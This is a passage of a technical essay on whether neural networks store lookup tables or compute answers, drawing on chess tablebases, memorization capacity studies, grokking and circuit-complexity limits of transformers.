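A larger network makes fewer mistakes, so it needs a smaller table of exceptions. The best designs had three to five hidden layers with about 50 to 100 units each. But to find every exception, the designers must already have the complete table and check the network against all of it.

These hybrids are also bigger than a simple array of best actions, which would do the same job because the hybrids return only the best action and not the scores. The array would take less than one megabyte for the horizontal system, which has about two million states and five actions, and about 18 megabytes for the vertical system, which has 36 million states and nine actions. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the exceptions more efficiently would reduce the vertical hybrid to about 21 megabytes, still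 slightly more than the array.

The hybrid is more likely to be smaller in the real systems. Covering the full range of speeds and distances in ACAS Xu would take over a billion states for each part of the system, so even an array of best actions would need about 450 megabytes per part.

Boniol and colleagues compressed lookup tables exactly without a network. They turned each table into a decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the input, and merged its identical parts. This works well because neighbouring states usually share an answer, as on the game maps. Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8. An array of best actions would have taken about 34 megabytes.

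The diagrams were faster too. On a desktop computer, a query took 0.45 microseconds on average with a diagram, 1.6 with a network and 123 with the original table. So looking up an answer in a very large table can be slower than a short calculation in practice as well as in theory. But the diagrams leave out the scores, so they can handle only one intruder at a time. Including the scores would make them much bigger.

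### Chess endings

Most chess programs carry their world model into the game. The rules of chess take up little space and predict the result of every move exactly. But time is short, so a program usually has to stop its search early and estimate who is winning. (Some networks choose moves without searching at all.)

An endgame tablebase replaces the estimate with an exact answer when few pieces remain. It stores the result of perfect play for every position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting both kings. Its builders work backwards from checkmate, finding the positions where one side can force a win in one move, then two, and so on.

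The program looks up positions in the tablebase during its search. Suppose there are ten pieces on the board and the tablebase covers positions with seven or fewer. Any line of play with three captures reaches a stored position, and the program can then read off the result even if checkmate is another 50 moves away. A tablebase that covers only a small part of the game can therefore improve the program's choice of moves well before the game reaches a stored position.

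Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a tablebase of all five-piece endings and some six-piece ones, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017). It also had about 4,000 opening positions that grandmasters had chosen. It therefore used stored answers at the beginning and end of the game and searched in between. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits much of the strength of Chinook, the world champion checkers program, to its eight-piece database. Researchers later combined such databases with search to solve checkers, showing that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw.

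Tablebases themselves trade storage for time. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, measured several ways to store the results of all endings with three to five pieces:

| Format | Storage | Time per query, relative to the uncompressed table |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed table | 119 GB | 1 |
| Decision diagram | 824 MB | 1.2 |
| Syzygy, the standard format | 396 MB | 13 |

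The decision diagram makes the table 144 times smaller and only about 20% slower. Syzygy halves the size again, but it takes about ten times as long as the diagram. Part of its saving comes from a small search. When a position allows a capture, the file can often store a value that compresses better than the true one, because the program that reads it tries the captures and corrects the answer. Syzygy therefore uses the rules of chess to work out some results instead of looking them all up.

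Tablebases grow quickly with the number of pieces. *nalimov tablebases*, a download page for the older Nalimov format, lists about 7 gigabytes for endings with up to five pieces and 1.15 terabytes for up to six. Syzygy needs about a seventh as much space for the six-piece set. The complete seven-piece Syzygy set takes 19 terabytes, and no complete set exists for more than seven pieces.

Chess has about 420 trillion legal positions with seven pieces and 38,000 trillion with eight, according to *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess. Adding one piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90 because the new piece can be any of several kinds and stand on any of dozens of squares. All the eight-piece endings would take about 1,700 terabytes at the same storage per position as the seven-piece set, and a full game starts with 32 pieces.

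Computing the tables would also take years. Koistinen (2026), in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, estimated about three years with 150 hard drives of 24 terabytes each, counting only wins for White. Another forum member replied that the five hours he allowed per ending was far too optimistic, although Koistinen had probably counted too many endings.

Lichess offers a partial eight-piece tablebase, which takes 69 terabytes. It covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn block each other on the same file, so neither can promote without a capture first. Captures lead to seven-piece endings in the existing tables, and all other moves lead to positions within the new set, so the builders could compute these positions without the rest of the eight-piece endings. The covered positions make up 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players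 reach.

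## A fixed number of parameters

Before training a neural network, its designers choose how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, it will have. Training changes only the values of these parameters, so their number limits how much the network can store. Computers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit or 32-bit number, but networks can use only a few of those bits to hold data.

### Bits per parameter

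Researchers measure a network's capacity by training it on random data. Such data has no patterns, so the network can reproduce it only by storing it.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) did this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. Their sequences contained 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Specifying one token takes 11 bits, so a whole sequence takes 704 bits.

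A trained network's predictions can serve as a code in which a token with predicted probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If the network gives each correct token a probability of one half, a 64-token sequence takes only 64 bits instead of 704, and the network must have retained the other 640. The researchers added up the retained bits and repeated the experiment with more and more sequences until the total stopped rising. For a network with 6.86 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences.

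Across network sizes, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, because networks trained with a better method might store more.

An earlier estimate for facts was lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, universities, employers and other details. They found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Reducing the parameters to eight bits each after training did not lower the capacity, but reducing them to four bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

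Part of the difference probably comes from what the two studies count. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the names and attributes, but their networks also had to learn how the sentences worked and recognize the same fact in different wordings. The networks trained on random sequences had nothing like this to learn. Training time also matters. A dataset just large enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter network would have passed through it more than 50,000 times.

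Neither explanation is complete. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used facts in the bare form "Paris, capital of, France", but with random contents, and showed each one up to 40,000 times. It still measured only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on its larger datasets. However, it looked for the smallest network that got every fact right, whereas the random-sequence method gives the network more than it can store and also counts partial recall.

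Their headline result is that the number of facts a network can memorize grows exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. This result leaves out the parameters that store those lists, which made up 99% of the total in the largest experiment. The exponential advantage disappears when they are included.

Other measurements show how much the figure depends on the method. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-sequence experiment on a network with 2.2 million parameters. Training for 16 times as long raised the result from 3.04 to 3.95 bits per parameter. They also trained small add-ons to a frozen network. Add-ons of nearly the same size stored between 2.0 and 3.1 bits per parameter, depending on which part of the network they modified. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026)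 measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers that had to memorize one random answer for each short input.

| Study | What the network memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.5–3.6 (16-bit), 3.8 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.95 after the longest training |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 2, or 1 for rarer facts |
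| Basareh and colleagues | Bare facts | 2.04–2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to short inputs | 0.785 |

### How many inputs there are

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with a billion parameters holds 450 megabytes. At 2 bits it holds 250.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and must name the next token after any input. Storing one answer takes 15.6 bits. There are 2.5 billion possible two-token inputs, so a table of answers would need about 11 billion parameters if each parameter stores 3.6 bits. For three-token inputs, it would need about 540 trillion. There are about 10^94 possible 20-token inputs, and a sentence can easily be longer than that.

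Therefore, no network can store a complete table. But almost all of those 10^94 inputs are gibberish nobody will ever type, and a table could give them all the same default answer.

The amount of text that networks learn from is a more realistic comparison. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about seven terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the text's size. Even if the text could be compressed to a tenth of its size, more than 99% of it would not fit.

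### When the data outgrow the network

A network that cannot store its training data might start computing answers or just do badly. To find out which, Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text, which does contain patterns.

The researchers trained networks on larger and larger collections of 64-token passages. A network's predictions on new text got worse as the collection approached the network's capacity, then improved quickly once the collection exceeded it. When given the first half of a passage, networks trained on the largest collections produced the second half about as often for passages they had never seen as for passages from their training data. Their successes therefore no longer depended on having memorized the passage.

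The researchers suggest that a network without room for each passage has to share information between passages, and that this makes it generalize. The results fit that explanation but do not establish it. They come from separate networks trained on different amounts of text, so they do not show a single network filling up and then switching from memorizing to generalizing. The measured fall in memorization also depends partly on the definition. For text, the researchers counted only what a network retained beyond what a larger, better-trained model could predict, and a small network trained on a lot of data rarely predicts text better than such a model. The shared information could also be common phrases and grammar, which are useful patterns but involve little calculation.

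*Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a similar contrast in arithmetic, where small transformers extended the rules to new cases and larger ones memorized the examples. But researchers have to look inside a network to see what it has learned instead of a lookup table, and they have done this most thoroughly for a much simpler task.

### Adding on a circle

In modular addition with the numbers 0 to 112, one adds two numbers and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so a complete table takes about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes.

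Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all of the other pairs right too. This delayed generalization is called grokking. (Morris and colleagues also use the word for the change they saw, but that change came with more data, whereas this one came with more training on the same data.)

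By examining the finished network, the researchers worked out how it added. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, using several circles at once. On circle k, the number a has the angle

wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle. It then combines them with a standard identity, which gives the position of the sum:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb).

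A second identity gives the sine. Finally, the network scores each answer c by cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. Sums above 112 cause no difficulty because the cosine repeats every 113 places.

One circle is not enough, because the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

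When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, but removing all the others improved it slightly. They also found that the circles develop gradually while the network still appears to be only memorizing. The sudden improvement on new pairs comes later, as the network loses its memorized answers.

This is strong evidence that the network computes its answers. It is a compressed policy whose internal arrangement matches the structure of the task, though it uses this arrangement to answer only one kind of question.

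However, it does not show that the network had to compute because it lacked room for the complete table. The network's published dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could hold more than 800,000 bits, nine times the size of the table. Even at Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per parameter, they could hold twice the table.

Later work supports the general method but not the idea that every network uses the same circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other types of network use different numbers of frequencies and that changing the training settings can produce different circuits. It proposes that they all implement the same, more abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the frequencies to a "lottery ticket" process, in which features that happen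 to start out well placed become dominant.

### A method whose cost does not grow

If the table fits, lack of space can't explain why training replaces it with a general method. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this happens because the general method can handle more examples without larger weights.

The cost they had in mind comes from weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes large parameters. Training minimizes

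prediction error + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A network can reduce its error by making its scores for the right answers larger, but this usually requires larger parameters. Training therefore strengthens whichever mechanism gets high scores from small parameters. Memorizing becomes more expensive with each new example, while the circles already give the right answer for it. The network memorizes first because that is quicker to learn, and later shifts to the cheaper method.

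To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, so that they could only memorize, and others that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric method. To reach equally high scores, the memorizing networks needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, but the others did not.

If the explanation is right, memorizing should be more efficient below some critical dataset size. The researchers trained a network on every pair until it added perfectly, then continued training it on a small subset. It lost the general method and got almost all the other pairs wrong, even though the subset contained no new or contradictory examples. The switch happened at about the same dataset size whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted. Near the critical size, some networks ended up with a mixture of the two methods. At least six of 200 runs settled at intermediate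 accuracy, 83% in one example.

The reasoning resembles the argument from description length, where a fixed program eventually becomes shorter than a growing table. But weight decay penalizes the squares of the parameters, not the number of bits needed to write them down. A parameter of 5 takes no more bits to write than one of 0.5, yet its penalty is a hundred times as large.

Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, because others had already seen delayed generalization without weight decay. It does matter in the ordinary set-up, though. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) trained ten networks at each of eight weight decay strengths. None generalized at 0.01 or below, all did between 0.1 and 1, three did at 2, and none did at 5.

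It is less clear that small parameters are the reason. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, for a given set-up, a network generalizes when the overall size of its parameters falls to a particular value. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) found that networks still generalized quickly and reliably when their parameters were repeatedly reset to their original overall size. On its account, generalization depends on how large each training update is relative to the parameters. Weight decay increases this ratio by shrinking the parameters.

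*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also found that networks generalized only with weight decay, but no single threshold on the paper's measure of parameter size predicted which networks would generalize. In one setting studied by *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), the solution with the smallest parameters memorizes without generalizing.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and reject the explanation based on weight decay. Their networks generalized without it, while their parameters grew. But they learned from the outputs of another network that had already mastered a similar task, so they did not have to discover the method from examples alone. Networks trained in the ordinary way without weight decay did not generalize in the time allowed.

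### Room or speed

Song and Ye used modular division to test directly whether networks generalize because they run out of room to memorize more examples. If so, networks too small to memorize the examples should generalize at once, and any larger network should memorize first.

The training set for 113 numbers had 6,328 examples. Memorizing the answers takes about 43,000 bits, or roughly 55,000 parameters at the measured capacity per parameter. The smallest networks that learned the task had slightly fewer parameters than memorization requires, so they must have learned a more compact solution. But many larger networks, which had enough parameters to memorize the examples, also generalized without memorizing them first.

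The researchers explain this by speed. They measured how long each network took to memorize random answers containing the same amount of information, and found that this depended on the fraction f of its capacity that the data would fill:

passes through the data ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f).

A network with twice the capacity it needs takes about 3,100 passes to memorize the data, while one with ten times the capacity it needs takes about 37. A network with little spare capacity may therefore learn the general method before it finishes memorizing, whereas a much larger one memorizes first and generalizes later.

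Across ten sets of numbers, the network size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing was a good guide to the smallest size at which the delay appeared in every run. That size was about a third smaller than predicted, so the rule needs adjusting for each set-up. For the largest sets, of 193 numbers or more, no size tested led the network to memorize first in every run.

In this task, a network with room for a table won't necessarily use one. Capacity matters mainly because it affects how fast the network memorizes. Training must also be able to find both methods, and most data has no method as compact as the circles.

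### Parameter count and description length

A network's parameter count gives an upper limit on its description length. A billion 16-bit parameters take two gigabytes, and the program that runs them is small by comparison. If a table takes more than two gigabytes even in its most compressed form, the network cannot contain it. The parameter count does not show how much shorter the network's description could be.

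*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) gives the example of a network whose 16-bit parameters contain only 11 or 12 bits of information each, because some values are much more common than others. Compression could reduce the two-gigabyte file to about 1.4 or 1.5 gigabytes without changing any parameters. The same network would retain only about 450 megabytes of random data.

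Many different parameter settings also produce the same behaviour. Reordering the 512 units in the addition network's middle layer, along with their connections, does not change its answers, so the roughly 3,900 bits needed to specify their order have no effect. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) identified weights in language models that can be removed or reversed in sign, in any combination, without changing the predictions they checked. They conclude that methods which count every distinct setting separately overstate a network's complexity.

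*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends the principle of minimum description length to neural networks. It links a network's compressibility to its local learning coefficient, a rough measure of how precisely the parameters must be set to keep the error low. Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ greatly on this measure.

The addition network is an extreme case. Its parameters take up about 450 kilobytes, while an ordinary program that gives the same answers takes up a few dozen bytes.

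### What training finds

Ordinary training changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. It does not search for the shortest program, so a network may use up its capacity on data that a shorter program would cover.

Basareh and colleagues tested this with facts that partly implied one another. In one set, whenever A was related to B, B was related to A in the same way, so a network could learn the rule and store only half the facts. When the researchers tuned only two training settings, the networks had to be as wide as for random facts. When they tuned several more, narrower networks were enough for all but the smallest datasets, so a shorter solution had been possible but tuning only two settings had not produced it.

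Networks can also store the same information twice. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) trained networks of 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people. Each fact appeared both in a biography and as a question and answer. The two formats competed for capacity, although a single copy of each fact would have been enough for both.

Irrelevant text also uses up capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge when seven eighths of the training tokens came from irrelevant text, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Marking the useful passages with a special token raised that fraction to a half.

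Networks may even lose what they have stored. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, restricted most parameters to three possible values, so each of these parameters could hold at most 1.58 bits. Their largest networks, with 50 million parameters, lost most of what they had learned earlier in training and ended with 6% of the knowledge of comparable 16-bit networks. Changing only how the size of the training steps decreased over time raised the final amount of knowledge more than fourfold.

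A small parameter count therefore does not guarantee that a network will replace entries with a rule. Memorizing can be easy for a large network, since a billion parameters provide more than enough capacity to memorize a 100-megabyte dataset. Whether such a network also learns a general method depends on the task and the training.

### Facts with no shorter form

Some facts, such as the year an obscure museum opened, cannot be replaced by a rule because they don't follow from anything else a network knows. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that specifying one such date takes nine bits if the possible dates cover about 500 years. A million of these dates would fill 2.5 million parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 4.5 million at 2 bits, however well the network reasons.

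Li tested this by asking real language models 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. The relationship was close enough to estimate the size of most models to within a factor of two.

Newer models were not measurably better at these questions than older models of the same size, although other research had found that models keep fitting more general ability into fewer parameters. Li's explanation is that better training can find more compact ways to reason or follow instructions but cannot compress an arbitrary date. A language model therefore has to store such facts in something like a lookup table, even if it computes many of its other answers.

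## A fixed number of layers

Designers also fix a network's number of layers before training. Each layer works on the output of the previous one, so the layers have to run one after another. A forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output, therefore has the same number of successive steps for a hard question as for an easy one.

A fixed number of layers limits the number of successive steps, not the total work. A network with 100 layers of 10,000 units computes a million values in a forward pass, but takes only 100 steps to do it. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in any order. If the network adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, it finishes in ten rounds. A calculation is harder to divide up when each step needs the result of the one before.

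A shallow network could avoid such a calculation by storing the answers in a table. Whether it has to do so depends on what it can compute in a single layer.

### Parity

The usual example is parity, which is whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. A program that reads one bit at a time can keep a single yes-or-no answer and flip it whenever it reads a 1. For 30 bits this takes 30 steps.

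Suppose a circuit has only two levels, with AND gates feeding into one OR gate. The gates can have any number of inputs and can also use the opposite of any bit. Each AND gate has to check all 30 bits. If it ignored one, it would accept two strings that differ only in that bit, and one of those has an even number of ones. Each AND gate can therefore accept only one string. The circuit needs 2^29 AND gates, or about 537 million, one for each string with an odd number of ones, which makes it a lookup table.

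An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. A tree of 29 such gates computes the parity of 30 bits in five levels by combining values in pairs, as in the addition example. Building each exclusive-or from AND and OR gates takes three gates and two levels, so the tree then has 87 gates and ten levels.

Adding one more level of AND and OR gates reduces the circuit from 537 million gates to 225. The new circuit divides the 30 bits into six groups of five. On the first level, 192 OR gates each rule out one of the 32 possible patterns in one group. The 30 bits have odd parity when an odd number of groups do, which can happen in 32 ways. On the second level, one AND gate checks for each of these ways by making sure that no group has a pattern of the wrong parity. A final OR gate combines the results.

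The improvement doesn't last as the strings get longer. For 1,000 bits, the same method needs tens of billions of gates. In 1986 the computer scientist Johan Håstad proved lower bounds for parity, which imply that with any fixed number of levels, the number of AND and OR gates must grow faster than any power of the string's length.

Threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1, avoid the problem. For a 30-bit string, the first level has 30 of these gates, with k running from 1 to 30, each connected to the whole string. If the string contains seven ones, the first seven gates output 1 and the rest output 0. A final gate adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. For eight ones, the result is 0. A 1,000-bit string needs only 1,001 gates, still in two levels.

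| Circuit for the parity of 30 bits | Levels | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AND gates into one OR gate | 2 | about 537 million |
| Groups of five, AND and OR gates | 3 | 225 |
| Tree of exclusive-or gates | 5 | 29 |
| Threshold gates | 2 | 31 |

A circuit with only two layers needs a lookup table if its gates can only compute AND and OR, but not if they can count. The program size required under the same time limit can therefore differ enormously between machines. Neural networks resemble the circuit that counts, because each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs before it responds.

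### Transformers as threshold circuits

A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers, and each layer updates all the lists in two stages. The first stage is attention, in which each position collects a weighted average of information from other positions. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and each can weight the positions differently. The second stage is a small feedforward network that processes each position's list separately. A longer text increases the computation in each layer but not the number of layers.

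Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that threshold circuits of constant depth can simulate such a network. They assume that the feedforward networks need little memory and that the number of bits in each of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A million tokens would mean a small multiple of 20 bits.

The main reason is that attention consists of sums, products and divisions, which threshold circuits can do in a fixed number of levels, even when a sum has one term for every token. Each transformer layer becomes a fixed number of levels of threshold gates, so a fixed number of layers does too. The number of gates grows only as a power of the text's length, so the circuit is too small to hold a table of every possible text. Computer scientists call the problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

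Merrill and Sabharwal need an unproved assumption, that the classes L and P are different, to show that these circuits can't solve a problem. L is the class of problems that a program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. P is the class that a program can solve in a time that grows as a power of that length. The circuits in their proof are regular enough that every problem they can solve is in L. Some problems in P are so general that a low-memory program for any one of them would give a low-memory program for every problem in P. If L and P are different, no such program exists, so a fixed-depth transformer can't solve those problems.

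The examples in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* are solving linear equalities and deciding whether a string fits an arbitrary context-free grammar, which may include rules that produce the empty string. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any type of network as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. This parallelism would be difficult to give up because it makes training on huge datasets practical.

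These exclusions apply to networks that must be correct on inputs of every length. A particular network could still solve every problem up to some length, and the exclusions can't be used to predict where it will start to fail.

### What nobody has proved

Most complexity theorists believe that L and P are different, but no one has proved it. No one has even proved that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class that matters for tracking the state of a world. *Topology inside NC1* (Allender, Pochuev and colleagues, 2026) defines NC¹ as the class of problems that circuits can solve in a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, using gates with a limited number of inputs. TC⁰ is contained in NC¹, NC¹ in L, and L in P, but no one has ruled out that all four are the same.

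Little has been proved about the limits of shallow circuits. Some constant-depth circuits combine AND gates, OR gates and gates that test whether the number of ones is divisible by 6. Allender and colleagues note that nobody knows whether such circuits, of reasonable size and designed separately for each input length, could solve every problem that takes exponential time. For circuits with only two levels of threshold gates, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026), in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, report that the best lower bounds had stayed below n² gates for a decade. They raise the bound above n², but this is still far from showing that any problem needs a number of gates that grows faster than every power of n.

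Recent mathematical results by AI haven't changed this. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science by an internal OpenAI model, up to early October. It includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, but no separation of TC⁰ from NC¹. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP and VNP are different. These classes are counterparts of P and NP for algebraic circuits, which add and multiply. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones.

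### Tracking a world without simulating each step

A finite-state machine, or finite automaton, can describe a small environment, with the agent's actions as the inputs that change its state. An agent could find out where a sequence of T actions leads by working through them one at a time, which takes T steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can reach the same answer in about log T layers.

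A ball is under one of five cups. Each input token swaps the cups in two positions, and the network has to find the ball after 1,024 swaps. It can combine each pair of consecutive swaps into a single rule instead of following the ball through every swap. For example, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 moves the cup in position 1 to position 3, the cup in position 2 to position 1, and the cup in position 3 to position 2. The first round of combining leaves 512 rules, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves a single rule that gives the ball's final position for every possible start.

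There are 120 ways to rearrange five cups, so the network could combine any two rearrangements with a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 rows. It would use this table 1,023 times to combine a sequence of 1,024 swaps. A table covering every possible sequence of that length would have 10^1,024 rows, since there are ten possible swaps at each step.

Such a network has a world model in the sense used here, because it stores how each action changes the world and uses this to compute the consequences of sequences that weren't in its training data. But it computes where the ball is after the 500th swap only when that position is needed, and its tenth layer doesn't correspond to the tenth swap. A researcher who expected one simulated moment per layer could easily conclude that the network had no model.

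For many machines, Liu and colleagues found even shallower shortcuts, whose depth doesn't grow with the number of steps. If a robot only turns left or right by 90 degrees, the order of the turns doesn't affect its final direction, so the network can count the left and right turns and subtract. More complicated machines may need several stages of this kind of counting, and Krohn–Rhodes theory, a branch of algebra, shows how to divide such machines into stages.

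A fixed number of layers is enough to track four cups, because every rearrangement breaks down into stages of counting in twos and threes. But David Barrington proved in the 1980s that any problem in NC¹ can be turned into a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, a construction that Allender and colleagues use. So if a fixed-depth transformer could track five cups through any number of swaps, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same.

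The construction with log T layers allowed a different design for each input length, so it left open whether an ordinary transformer design could do the same. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with a simple, regular design can simulate any finite-state machine that accepts or rejects strings, if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Such transformers can also decide whether a path connects two points in a network. Under the usual unproved assumptions, fixed-depth transformers can do neither.

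The second problem is close to finding a route on the 1,000-by-1,000 grid. Suppose a circuit has computed the lengths of all shortest routes of up to k moves between pairs of cells. It can then find the lengths of all shortest routes of up to 2k moves by checking every cell as a possible halfway point for each pair. Twenty rounds of doubling cover routes of up to a million moves, whereas the parallel search described earlier could need half a million rounds.

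This method takes a huge amount of computation, because each round checks a million halfway points for each of a trillion pairs, or 10^18 combinations. By the last round, the circuit has computed the route lengths for the entire grid, which is enough to fill the table of first moves, and it repeats all this for every decision. A limit on depth alone doesn't rule out planning on the spot, but planning at low depth may take an impractical number of units.

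The logarithm of a realistic input length is small, about 20 for a million tokens. In a discussion on Computational Complexity (2025) of how such theory applies to real networks, one commenter remarked that even "shallow" networks now have hundreds of layers. Each round of combining may take more than one layer, and a network also needs layers for other computations, but a limit that is severe in theory may be mild at the lengths people use. In the experiments in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, the depth that transformers needed to learn finite-state machines closely matched the theoretical requirement.

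### When shortcuts fail

The existence of a shortcut doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a variety of finite-state machines and found that ordinary training did produce shortcuts, but that these were brittle. Networks that had learned parity became less accurate on strings that were longer than those in training or had an unusual proportion of ones.

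Parity shows how this could happen. Suppose a network learns parity from random 40-bit strings. It can count the 1s and look up whether that count is odd, which takes a table with only 41 rows. But most strings have a count near 20, and fewer than one in a million has 35 or more 1s. The network may never learn the right entries for those high counts, and it has no entries for counts above 40. A program that flips its answer each time it reads a 1 would be right for all strings, including the rare and longer ones, because it doesn't use the count.

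The network with the table is a compressed policy because it replaces a trillion possible strings with a few dozen entries. It would pass any ordinary test on strings like those it was trained on. The deeper method, which combines bits in pairs, would generalize better to strings with unusual proportions of ones, although it too would run out of layers on long enough strings.

### Composing functions

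Some limits on transformers don't depend on unproved assumptions. Suppose a prompt lists the boss and the best friend of each of 1,000 people, and then asks who is the best friend of Ana's boss. To answer, the network has to apply one function, then apply another to the result.

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou study whether a single transformer layer can do this. Their proof replaces the layer with three people. Faye has the list of best friends, Grace has the list of bosses, and Xavier knows the question is about Ana. Faye has to send Xavier her information without knowing who Ana's boss is, and the size of the layer limits the length of her message.

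If there are n people and the friendships are random, Faye's whole list takes n log₂ n bits, or about 9,966 bits for 1,000 people. If her message is R bits too short, Xavier gives the wrong answer with a probability of at least

R / (3n log₂ n).

With half the necessary bits, he is wrong at least one time in six. Faye's simplest strategy is to leave out half of her list, which makes him wrong about half the time, so his minimum error rate is between these two values.

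*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* also points out that Grace's list hardly matters, because the proof simply gives Xavier the name of Ana's boss. The layer can't retrieve one entry from a long list when the list's owner doesn't know which entry is needed. An agent with limited memory faces the same difficulty when it has to summarise its observations before learning which problem it must solve. A second layer would help, because the network could find the boss in the first layer and look up the friend in the second.

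Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend this kind of result to any fixed number of layers L. They consider decoder-only transformers, the type used in most language models, in which each position receives information only from earlier positions. They prove that such a network can't compose L functions in sequence if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is the length of the prompt, H is the number of heads, d is the length of the lists of numbers and p is the number of bits in each number. Adding one more layer makes the same task exponentially easier.

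Earlier research had suggested that proving an unconditional limit on transformers would require a breakthrough on threshold circuits. Chen, Peng and Wu avoid this requirement for decoder-only networks by using the fact that early positions must do their processing without any information about later text. General threshold circuits don't have this restriction.

However, the theorem applies only to extremely long prompts. Take a small network with 16 heads, lists of 64 numbers and 16 bits per number, so that H · d · p is 16,384. With one layer, the right-hand side is the 16th root of n, so the prompt must have at least 10^67 tokens. With two layers, it is the 256th root, and the prompt must have more than 10^1,000 tokens. The theorem shows that a fixed number of layers is a limit regardless of how L and P are related, but it doesn't explain any mistake that a current language model makes.

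### Chaining facts in one pass

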